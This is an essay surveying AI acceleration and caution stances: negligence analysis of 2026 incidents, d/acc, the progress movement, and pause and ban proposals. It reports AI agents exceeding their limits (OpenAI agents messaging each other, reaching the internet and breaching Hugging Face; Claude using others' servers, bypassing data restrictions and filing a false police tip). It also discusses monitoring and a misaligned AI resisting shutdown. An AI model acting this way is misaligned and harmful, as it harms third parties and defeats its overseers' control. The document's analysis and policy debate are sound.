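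OpenAI had a reason to leave some safeguards off when testing what the models could do, because a safeguard that stops a model from hacking also spoils a test of how well it hacks. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which lets staff watch what a model does without limiting what it can do.

OpenAI hasn't said what the extra monitoring would have cost, but it has said that responding to the incident took a lot of engineering work and brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". At the end of August, its largest planned run of one important kind of training was still on hold. Even a one-in-ten chance of preventing this would have justified spending a tenth of what the incident cost OpenAI, before counting the harm to Hugging Face. OpenAI had already built the monitors, so the extra monitoring would almost certainly have cost less than that.

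Leaving the monitors off was careless by the negligence test, though hindsight makes the case look a bit stronger than it was. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the monitors it had in June might have missed the early signs. The agents also exploited flaws in other companies' software that nobody knew about. But the barge's owner couldn't have known which rope would fail either, only that barges break loose, and OpenAI had a comparable warning. In late May one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand what those messages meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

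### Anthropic's tests on real websites

Anthropic's cases are harder to judge because the harm was small. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude running commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September.

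The best-known case happened on 18 July. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, more than eleven weeks later.

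The potential harm (L) was low here, though not zero, since a more plausible tip could have wasted detectives' time or raised a family's hopes. The burden of precautions (B) was low too, because Anthropic could have had the model practise on copies of websites or blocked it from sending forms. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that by October the company had gone further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. American courts generally don't let juries treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because that would discourage repairs. Still, the change suggests that the company could bear the burden.

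P depends on how many page visits you count. A model that visits one random page will probably do nothing regrettable, but over thousands of pages it is quite likely to do something regrettable at least once. Anthropic's earlier incidents give a rough illustration. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, and that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found three such incidents in 141,006 test runs, about one in 47,000. A manager could sensibly ignore that risk for a single run, but at that rate the chance of at least one incident across all the runs was about 95 percent. A precaution such as checking the internet connection protects every run at once.

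Whether Anthropic should have foreseen this depends on what it knew at the time. In a letter to the company, the office of Texas congressman Greg Casar rightly asked whether anyone inside or outside had warned it of the risk before the summer's incidents. Anthropic knew by the end of July, at the latest, that its tests could reach real systems, so it has a weaker excuse for any case after that date. The false tip came earlier, but letting a model send forms to strangers' websites at random still looks mildly careless, because the precaution would have taken so little effort. The police and the victims' families had never agreed to take part in the test.

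### Do accidents slow progress?

Conditional accelerationists often cite nuclear power as an example. It has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, but many countries turned against it after a few frightening accidents. Andreessen blames excessive precaution, while conditional accelerationists reply that the accidents themselves caused much of the backlash.

Italy fits their story well, because its nuclear operators had done nothing wrong but lost their industry to carelessness and bad luck elsewhere. In 1987, the year after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum. Italy shut its last reactors in 1990, although none of them had Chernobyl's design. In 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, Italians voted against bringing nuclear power back.

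Other countries fit this pattern less well. France kept connecting new reactors to its grid through the 1990s. American power companies had started cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because reactors cost too much and demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast. Accidents can stop a technology, most easily where voters get a direct say or where the technology was already in financial trouble. The accidents also did little to slow nuclear weapons programmes, which governments wanted for other reasons. An AI disaster might similarly stop useful consumer products without stopping military AI.

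The local votes against data centres in November 2026 are a more recent test of the premise, but they support it less clearly than the lopsided result suggests. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Ohio towns such as Granville and Urbana banned data centres outright, while others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. In a university poll the month before, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

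But the voters Trapnell describes were worried about water, electricity, land and noise. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution. In Texas the argument was partly about tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the state's tax break for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion, and quotes an organiser in El Paso who said rural voters had noticed officials closing schools while giving billions to data centres. These objections did not depend on fear of rogue AI agents, and making the models perfectly safe would not have reduced their water use.

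These votes support the broader premise that people turn against a technology when it burdens them and they see little in return. If that is right, a company that wants to avoid a backlash has to pay for the power lines as well as test its models. The safe accelerationists' third principle, fairness, fits this evidence better than their second.

The best evidence that accidents slow AI comes from inside the industry. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its own training and moved staff to security and safety work without pressure from voters. Anthropic had to answer questions from Congress. An accident can delay progress simply because the company has to stop and fix what went wrong.

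In spring 2026 the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Failing the Future*, warned accelerationists that if they don't help to manage AI's real harms, "politics will stop the progress". He argued that people can see the harms and assign blame for them, but find the benefits harder to trace back to AI. He expected other developers to match the most advanced models' abilities within about nine months, so one company's restraint protects the public only temporarily. Without some minimum regulation, the least careful company can damage the reputation of all the others. He thought the accelerationists' strategy of stalling would probably last until the midterms and then fail around 2028, when candidates would turn to laws that accelerationists had no part in writing.

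However, the backlash argument only gives companies a reason to avoid accidents that people notice. It doesn't cover harm that stays hidden, or an accident that leaves nobody alive to object. A company that cared only about backlash might even do some damage by preventing small, visible failures while ignoring the underlying dangerous flaw. The position therefore also needs the claim that harming people is bad, and its holders should want companies to publish their near misses, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

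### Would anyone disagree?

If conditional acceleration means only that AI should be developed quickly and safely, most people in this debate could accept it without changing anything they say or do.

The four premises rule some people out. Jezos and bayeslord attach no conditions to speed, many supporters of a long pause deny that practical precautions exist, and people who think AI is mostly hype deny the benefits. That still leaves a very large middle, whose members all want AI to be fast and safe but can support opposite laws. Some safe accelerationists want developers to release their models for anyone to download, at least up to some level of danger, so that society gets used to new abilities gradually. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a similar lesson from the attack on his company, arguing in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)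 that safety requires openness and "broad access to AI for every defender". Critics who also want fast, safe AI answer that attackers get access too, and that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

People who hold this position should first be able to name something that is going too slowly. If they can't, they are probably just in favour of caution. Taken literally, accelerationism means that AI is advancing too slowly and should be sped up, which is an odd thing to believe if you also think society needs time to adapt. A sceptic can fairly ask how fast it should go and what should change. One good answer is that different kinds of AI can move at different speeds. Governments could put more money into systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let general-purpose chatbots advance more slowly. (Defensive accelerationism, the subject of the next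 section, builds a programme on this idea.) Someone else might want hospitals to adopt existing models sooner.

The safety conditions also have to be specific enough that someone could show a developer had failed to meet them. "We take safety seriously" is too vague for that. OpenAI adopted a better rule after the Hugging Face incident. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outsider with access to the records could check whether they did. A condition for releasing a model should be just as definite and should specify who judges the test results. The developer should set it before seeing those results, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a bad result doesn't count.

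Holders of the position must then accept the delay when a condition fails, even if a competitor gets ahead. A later section describes how AI companies have behaved when faced with this choice.

The position also involves a political commitment. Leicht used "accelerationists" broadly, to mean all "those who want to reap the rewards of advanced AI, and soon", and thought that the groups lobbying in their name served many of them badly. He noticed that OpenAI had published a plan for preparing society for rapid AI progress while the accelerationist camp's political operatives kept fighting modest safety bills, and suspected that the plan was meant to cover for that opposition. He wanted moderates to fund their own candidates and back a federal law that would at least provide outside oversight of AI companies and help for workers.

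Leicht also asked readers to imagine a moderate politician in a primary debate whose rival has just called for a pause because AI is putting American lives and jobs at risk. The moderate has to explain why going ahead is worth the danger, and what other than a pause would reduce it. Leicht admitted that he didn't know the answer, and urged accelerationists to work one out before they needed it.

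## Steering progress: defensive accelerationism and the progress movement

The moderate politician in Leicht's example could say that some technologies protect people from other technologies, and that governments and companies should speed up the protective ones. People who hold this view ask which technologies to speed up before they ask how fast technology in general should advance. Vitalik Buterin has built a programme called d/acc on this view, and several writers in the progress movement hold some version of it.

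### Differential development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in 2002, in *Existential Risks*, because he thought that with so many independent governments, nobody could fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology. If the ban covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, a little cheating does only a little damage. But many people at the time worried about tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, and a single escape of those could kill everyone.

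Bostrom thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted researchers to get vaccines, sensors and protective gear ready, and he wanted biological weapons delayed for as long as possible. This approach, called differential development, speeds up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of speeding up or slowing down everything.

The order in which people invent technologies can matter even if they eventually invent them all. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that people did not have to start crossing oceans before they discovered vaccines. If vaccines had come first, the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that European ships brought.

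Twenty years after Bostrom's paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to turn the idea into something research funders and regulators could use. They separate technologies that increase a particular risk from those that reduce it, and divide the second group into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself, like the coded locks the American military began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A defensive technology protects people from the dangerous thing without changing it, as a vaccine does. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal plant.

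In AI, alignment research would be a safety technology because it changes how a model behaves. Software that catches intruders is a defensive technology. A program that can only design drugs might be a substitute for a general-purpose agent that can also do so.

Sandbrink and colleagues admit that the approach only works if someone can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous and can change when technologies arrive. They think both are sometimes possible. Solar power is a good example of changing the timing. Sandberg notes that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped has doubled. Ten doublings, or roughly thousandfold growth, cut the price to about 11 percent of its starting level. People who bought the early panels therefore helped lower the price of later ones.

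Sandberg explains that protective projects also have an advantage over prohibitions because a useful defence needs only one backer. If ten funders decide independently and each has a 30 percent chance of funding it, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will. A prohibition is harder to maintain because a dangerous release can go ahead if a single laboratory misjudges it. If twenty laboratories decide independently and each has a 5 percent chance of making that mistake, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will.

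None of these writers recommended only speeding up beneficial technologies. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the revised journal version of the 2022 paper, renamed the approach but kept the option of delaying or halting technologies that increase risk. That option is easily dropped in practice, because researchers welcome new money and fight restrictions.

Bostrom's own list shows how hard it can be to decide which technologies to speed up. In 2002 he included superintelligence, because he thought people would have to face its dangers sooner or later and that having it early would help them build defences against self-copying machines. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen objects that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, getting it early makes everything worse. He suspects that few people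 would now count building superintelligence as protective, and that opinion changed partly because discussion moved from tiny machines to AI. Even so, he now finds it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to build its defences, which he calls "an unsettling prospect".

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after Andreessen's manifesto, and he agrees with much of it. He points out that both world wars are visible as dips on a chart of life expectancy over the last century, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine dwarf them. This makes him very uneasy about arguments for slowing technology down. But he denies that the gains come by themselves. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because people worried about the climate and funded engineers to improve them.

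He worries that a mind more capable than ours might wipe us out. He also worries that AI could let a small elite rule a whole country, because machines would do the watching and fighting that rulers have always needed other people to do. He therefore distrusts plans to make AI safe by putting one organisation in charge of it. He ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather have a single body monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it, and most respondents in each chose to wait. The polls probably reached mostly people who already follow him, so they are weak evidence about the public.

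The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Buterin connects these through the balance between offence and defence, meaning how easy it is to attack people compared with protecting them. He argues that people who are easy to attack will accept a powerful protector out of fear, and the protector may never leave, while small communities that can easily defend themselves have less need of a strong ruler. His favourite example is Switzerland, where mountains discouraged invaders and the cantons kept much of their power. The argument is plausible, but Afghanistan is also mountainous and has not developed a similar system of free government. Easy defence may help free government survive where it already exists but do little to create it.

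Buterin sorts defence into four domains:

| Domain | What people need protection from | An example of his |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, which kept Ukraine connected |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Filtering the air in buildings |
| Cyber | Attacks where everyone agrees who the attacker is | A separate chip in a phone that stays secure even after a hacker takes over the rest |
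| Information | Deception, where people may disagree about who is deceiving whom | Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post when users from across the political spectrum approve it |

In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he imagines how the biological defences might work together against a new virus in 2042. Cheap testers can detect the virus in a breath, filters already clean the air in most buildings, and about 60 percent of people wear masks or stay home when a tester signals that they should. The pandemic ends in two months without a mandatory lockdown. An outbreak shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so several partial measures can stop it together. Suppose each patient would normally infect 2.5 people. If filters halve that to 1.25, and masks and staying home cut it by another 40 percent, it drops to 0.75 and the outbreak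 dies out. Either measure alone would leave the number above one.

He also explains why he wants decentralisation, defence and acceleration together. Decentralising technology while neglecting defence makes it easier for everyone to attack everyone. Pursuing defence through central control may lead to universal surveillance, run by governments that make dangerous mistakes of their own. If people give up on acceleration, he expects whoever cheats to get ahead.

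This is more convincing for viruses and hackers than for superintelligence, as Buterin knows. In 2023 he suggested building AI as a tool that people steer rather than as an independent agent, then connecting it more and more closely to human brains, and perhaps eventually merging the two. Nielsen reports that well-informed people disagree even about whether brain-computer interfaces are protective, and that both sides consider the answer obvious. One side argues that the interfaces might help humans keep up with AI, and the other that a company or government could use them to influence what people think.

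### Liability and an emergency brake

Buterin thought the most compelling reply to his first essay came from people who work on AI safety. They said his plan would be fine if the world had fifty years, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, they argued, people also have to slow down the dangerous technologies, which means regulation that annoys powerful people.

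Buterin is wary of regulation that fits only current conditions. California's bill SB-1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and then the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

*d/acc* therefore starts with liability, which lets victims sue without requiring lawmakers to predict what AI will look like. Buterin would prefer to hold users liable, because they decide what the AI does. That would push developers to build tools that do what their users want, since users won't want to be liable for an agent they can't control. But many users are poor or anonymous, so he also considers holding developers and companies that offer AI as a service liable.

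He also makes a stranger suggestion, that the owner of equipment should be liable if an AI hacks into it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. If OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's computers to cause a catastrophe in July 2026, Hugging Face might have had to pay, although it was a victim itself. That seems unfair, but the rule would give every hospital and power company a reason to secure its computers before an attack. A fairer version might apply only to owners who skipped cheap precautions, as in the negligence test.

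If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in ordinary laptops. The hardware would stop running unless it received new signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock all such hardware worldwide, so nobody could quietly exempt an army or a favoured company.

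The design is clever, but it fits poorly in a programme for spreading power out, because each of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. They could only stop everyone at once, which is harder to abuse than the power to choose who can keep running AI, but one of them could still threaten a shutdown and demand something in return. The scheme also works only for hardware that contains the chip, so governments would have to require the chip years before an emergency.

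Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier, so the point of a delay is to gain time to build defences. He still prefers them to stopping construction. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu, 2026) reports that when the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI data centres, Buterin answered that the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent would be better.

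### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company trains a model that finds security flaws in computer code. The model can help defenders fix those flaws or help attackers use them to break in.

Attackers have less work to do than defenders, because they need only one flaw on one machine where it hasn't been fixed. A defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything and get every user to install it. But defenders can run the model before they release their software, and once they remove a flaw from a program, attackers can never use it there again. Over many years this probably favours defenders, if people keep fixing flaws faster than they write new ones. In the meantime, who has the advantage depends on how quickly defenders can make the fixes.

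If such models doubled the number of flaws people find in a year, from 50,000 to 100,000, and the share that attackers exploit stayed at 1 percent, attackers would still be using 1,000 flaws a year instead of 500.

Fixing flaws can easily fall behind finding them. If the model reports 5,000 flaws to the maintainers of the affected programs, and they have time to fix only 200, anyone with a similar model can look for the other 4,800. A large company can pay staff to catch up, but volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software in their spare time.

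So asking whether a flaw-finding model is protective or dangerous isn't very useful. If finding flaws becomes much easier and fixing them doesn't, a supporter of differential development should put money into fixing them. That could mean paying maintainers, training models to write and test fixes, and giving defenders a model some months before everyone else. Delangue's proposal to give every defender broad access to AI would do little for those who already have more reported flaws than they can handle, unless the AI also helps fix them.

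Formal verification, which Buterin mentions in his essays, favours defenders more clearly. It means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. If a proof rules out a whole class of mistakes, defenders gain a lot and attackers gain almost nothing. The specification can still be wrong, and most existing software has no such proof, but AI could make the proofs much easier to write.

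### The progress movement

Collison and Cowen's *We Need a New Science of Progress* (2019), in The Atlantic, called for research into why some places and periods advance much faster than others. They defined progress to include economic, scientific, cultural and organisational advances as well as new machines. They wanted the field to be more like medicine than biology, trying to improve things as well as understand them. Improving things requires a view about which changes count as improvements, so supporters of progress have to decide what to do about danger.

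Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, treats safety as part of progress. He thinks technology probably creates risk by default, and safety when people deliberately aim for it. In *How factories were made safe* (2021), he looks at American factories in the early twentieth century, when injured workers had to sue their employers and often lost. States then passed laws making employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. Accidents became a business expense, and employers set about preventing them. This history supports Buterin's hope for liability, with the caution that factory accidents happened often enough for employers to learn from them.

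Nielsen describes a similar process as a safety loop. Three de Havilland Comets, among the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year of service. Passengers could see the danger, so other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. The loop works badly when harm is slow, spread thinly over many people or hard to measure. Nielsen argues that in those cases people have had to build other institutions to make technology safer.

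Supporters of progress mostly regard the slowdown in economic growth since about 1970, which Cowen called "the Great Stagnation", as a failure. Nielsen suggests that part of it may be a consequence of learning to manage risk, since in earlier decades companies introduced leaded petrol, asbestos and the pesticide DDT with little opposition. He calls this a possibility and doesn't estimate how much of the slowdown it explains.

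Members of the movement disagree more sharply about AI. Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody can predict the long-run effects of such a large change, and that society should go ahead anyway. His argument is a problem for differential development, which depends on predicting which technologies will be protective and which will be dangerous.

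Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, answered Andreessen with *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* (2023). He accepts that technology has benefited people enormously, but doubts that they will automatically handle much more powerful technology well. He is hopeful about technology but thinks the outcome depends on whether humanity becomes wise enough to use it, a view he calls techno-humanism. In *How to Be a Wise Optimist About Science and Technology?* (2024), Nielsen describes a similar "wise optimist", who takes the dangers of science as seriously as its benefits and is as ambitious about safety as about new abilities. Both Ngo and Nielsen think AI could be an existential risk, so they can't treat it as just another invention delayed by people's fears.

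Some of this is a disagreement about numbers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) distinguishes more science, which brings forward a period when people can do terrible things with new technology, from better science, which might lower the risk in each year of that period. Suppose the period would start twenty years before some date people care about, with a 0.1 percent risk of disaster each year, or about 2 percent in total. If faster science makes the period start a year earlier, the yearly risk has to fall by about 5 percent to keep the total the same.

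A 5 percent improvement sounds modest, but the report's author wrote a long defence of the idea that better science would lower the risk, then moved it to an appendix after finding that it probably made little difference to the results. Well-run science in general may offer only weak protection, and anyone who wants real protection probably has to fund specific defences.

D/acc and the progress movement overlap, and they share some speakers. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), which ended a day about defensive technology, included Buterin and the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado, both familiar to people who read about progress.

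### Who benefits and who decides

In politics, a progressive is usually someone on the left who wants to reduce inequality and make powerful institutions accountable to the public. Supporters of the progress movement may or may not be progressives in this sense. The two groups can ask different questions about the same AI system.

Chinasa Okolo's editorial in Science, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), is a good statement of the political kind. She proposes public-interest AI as the inverse of accelerationism. Progress would be fairer and more sustainable, developers would be democratically accountable for it, and AI would follow public values, not only private interests.

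Suppose a company builds an excellent system for blocking hackers and sells it only to large banks. Under differential development, this is a protective technology that the company should build sooner. Okolo's standard also requires asking what happens to a small clinic that can't afford it, and whether anyone outside the company had a say. The clinic might end up worse off if attackers give up on the banks and look for easier targets.

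Buterin shares some of these concerns. He wants vaccines that any well-equipped clinic could make from published instructions, and he worries that private companies own most of the leading defensive projects. Markets tend to underfund defences that protect everyone, because people who don't pay also benefit, so he has worked on other ways to fund them. In one, AI models compete to estimate how much each project contributed to a result, and human jurors check a random sample.

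But he wants to reduce people's dependence on central authorities, while democratic accountability normally requires an authority that can make companies obey. His complaint is reasonable. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne, and public ownership of an AI system wouldn't prevent that kind of mistake. Fair access doesn't make a product safe either. If a model can help people make a biological weapon, distributing it more equally increases the danger.

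Okolo's case is strongest on the issues that supporters of progress discuss least. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observes that e/acc, d/acc, effective altruism and progress studies are movements of people who feel able to shape technology. For many others, technology is something other people do to them, even when it helps. He adds that some of the largest steps forward in history, such as voting and civil rights, weren't inventions, and that giving up lead and asbestos was also progress.

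### Can anyone choose the direction?

Everyone in this part of the debate assumes that people can push technology in one direction more than another. Sandberg gives some reasons to doubt this. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his new machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let a physicist publish work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber.

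Even defensive technology can be dangerous. Nielsen's example is the missile defence system that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. Because it would have protected Americans from Soviet missiles, it might have made an American first strike more likely, or frightened the Soviet Union into striking before the system was ready. He concludes that people should keep re-examining whether a technology is protective and get independent opinions from different sources.

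Differential development is especially hard to apply to frontier models. Sandberg thinks it works best when a protective technology acts directly on a known problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. A model that gets better at biology can help design a vaccine or a virus. A developer can train it to refuse requests about viruses, but can't easily teach it only the biology that protects people. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (2025) finds the same problem in engineering. If AI lets more people solve more technical problems and the rules stay the same, somebody is more likely to build something harmful, whatever the developer intended.

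This difficulty also applies to alignment research. Nielsen and others argue that some of it has probably sped up the arrival of superintelligence. A model that reliably does what people ask is safer to use, but it's also a much better product, so it brings in money for training the next one.

Some steering is still possible. We can see without predicting the future of AI that cleaner indoor air would slow an epidemic, and that companies that make DNA to order should check what they are making. Sandberg also recommends encryption that a quantum computer couldn't break, which engineers are already developing although no such computer exists yet. People have a fair amount of control over particular defences like these and over who gets access to a model first, but much less over what a more capable general-purpose model will be good for.

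Timing is the bigger problem. A company can replace its best model within months, but fitting air filters in schools and offices takes years. Buterin set his story of the defeated virus in 2042. The critics he took most seriously thought superintelligence might come about six years after he was writing, around 2031. If they are right, many of his defences will arrive about a decade late unless someone builds them much faster or slows AI down.

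## Cautious stances: slowing, pausing and prohibiting

People who want to slow AI down, often lumped together as doomers, make three different proposals. Some want AI's capabilities to grow more slowly. Others want developers to stop for a fixed time or until they pass a test. A third group wants governments to ban superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Someone can support one of these proposals and think the others are useless or even dangerous.

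### Pacing

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without stopping their growth, so that safety work can keep up. Its best-known supporters run AI companies. A later section describes Amodei's plan and OpenAI's proposed limits. Amodei expects that under pacing "progress will still seem fast", according to the essay reprinted by Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

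Governments could slow AI development by capping the computing power used to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains why a cap wouldn't stop progress. Developers would keep finding better data and algorithms, which would give them better models from the same amount of computation. Suppose that each year developers now triple their computation and better algorithms double what they get from it. Their effective computation then grows sixfold a year, or 216-fold in three years. With computation capped, it would grow only eightfold in three years.

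Pacing requires someone to decide when to raise the cap, though not when to restart development. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that holds the cap for a fixed period. After that, an organisation founded at the start of the agreement would specify when developers could safely go further. Finke assumes countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations, since nobody could switch off another country's chips.

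### Pausing

A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI above some level of capability. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a six-month pause, with outsiders able to verify that laboratories had stopped, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check.

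More than 31,000 people signed the letter. According to The Decoder, they included Steve Wozniak, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. The companies did not pause, and no government intervened. The letter was unclear about when a pause should end. It proposed six months, but its signatories also wanted rules that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that developers might not meet in six months, or even in decades.

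PauseAI, a volunteer movement founded in 2023, wants the whole world to stop developing frontier models, with no set end date, until people have learned to build them safely and can control them democratically. In its 2024 proposal, it asked for an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear plants, to approve large training runs. It also accepted that researchers may never solve alignment, in which case the pause should be permanent.

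The PauseAI movement is small but growing. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, report that it has volunteers in more than 15 countries and spent less than $600,000 in its first three years (*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). About 90 people came to its rally at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November 2026, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), and Anadolu reported that hundreds marched in London later that month. The German group also reports that 153 professors, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, signed an appeal for an AI safety agreement.

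### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this is a ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. More than 134,000 people have signed. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates. Such different people can agree on one sentence more easily than on a policy, and the statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban.

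*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft regulates computation instead. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that a new international agency monitors. Even at full capacity, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an unmonitored group of chips could not quickly exceed the training limit.

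That training limit is a tenth of the one PauseAI proposed in 2024. A ban on superintelligence written this way would forbid a lot of training that companies already do and be stricter than many proposals for a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because they don't think anyone can tell how much further progress would produce a superintelligence. The treaty would have no end date, though its members would review it every three years.

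ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies lawmakers, also wants a ban. Its Canadian *Campaign Statement* asks the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, and lists an MP signing for the Bloc Québécois among its supporters. The group is better known for its work in Britain, where it had won the support of 125 parliamentarians after sixteen months, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. But those parliamentarians signed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, so they may not all support a ban.

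If a ban can end, someone must decide when the conditions for ending it have been met. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest several conditions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a single AI project that the whole world can monitor. Finke examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none set out criteria for its own ending. People could argue endlessly about whether a vague condition, such as scientific consensus, had been met. A precise condition is easier to check, but companies would spend heavily on satisfying its wording without necessarily making AI safe.

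### Only one try

Engineers usually get new things wrong at first, find out why, and fix them. The main argument for caution is that this won't work for an AI system more capable than the people who built it.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem of artificial superintelligence (ASI) to sending a probe to Mars. The Viking 1 engineers knew that nobody could repair the lander in person, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to look after its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never heard from the lander again. Radio updates were a good way to correct mistakes, but they couldn't correct a mistake that broke the radio link.

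Developers can correct a flawed AI system as long as they can retrain it or turn it off. A system whose goals conflict with theirs has a reason to prevent both. If it is more capable than they are, it may succeed, and they won't get another chance to correct it. They therefore have to learn how to control such a system by experimenting on weaker ones. But a weaker system that reasons well may behave well only because it predicts that it would lose a conflict with its developers. Yudkowsky compares such experiments to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

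People who disagree with Yudkowsky mostly accept that there will be a first dangerous system, but think researchers can learn a lot before then. In the discussion of his post on LessWrong, one reader quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects "a lot of feedback about what works" from experiments and trial and error. Yudkowsky doubts that researchers will learn enough, though he doesn't deny that they will learn something.

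Suppose an AI design has twenty flaws, any of which would be fatal in a superintelligence, and tests on weaker models have a 95 percent chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all twenty is only about 36 percent. If the tests had a 99 percent chance of catching each flaw, the chance of catching them all would rise to about 82 percent. A design that failed only when several things went wrong at once would do better. Nobody knows how close these numbers are to the real ones, and historical analogies can't supply them.

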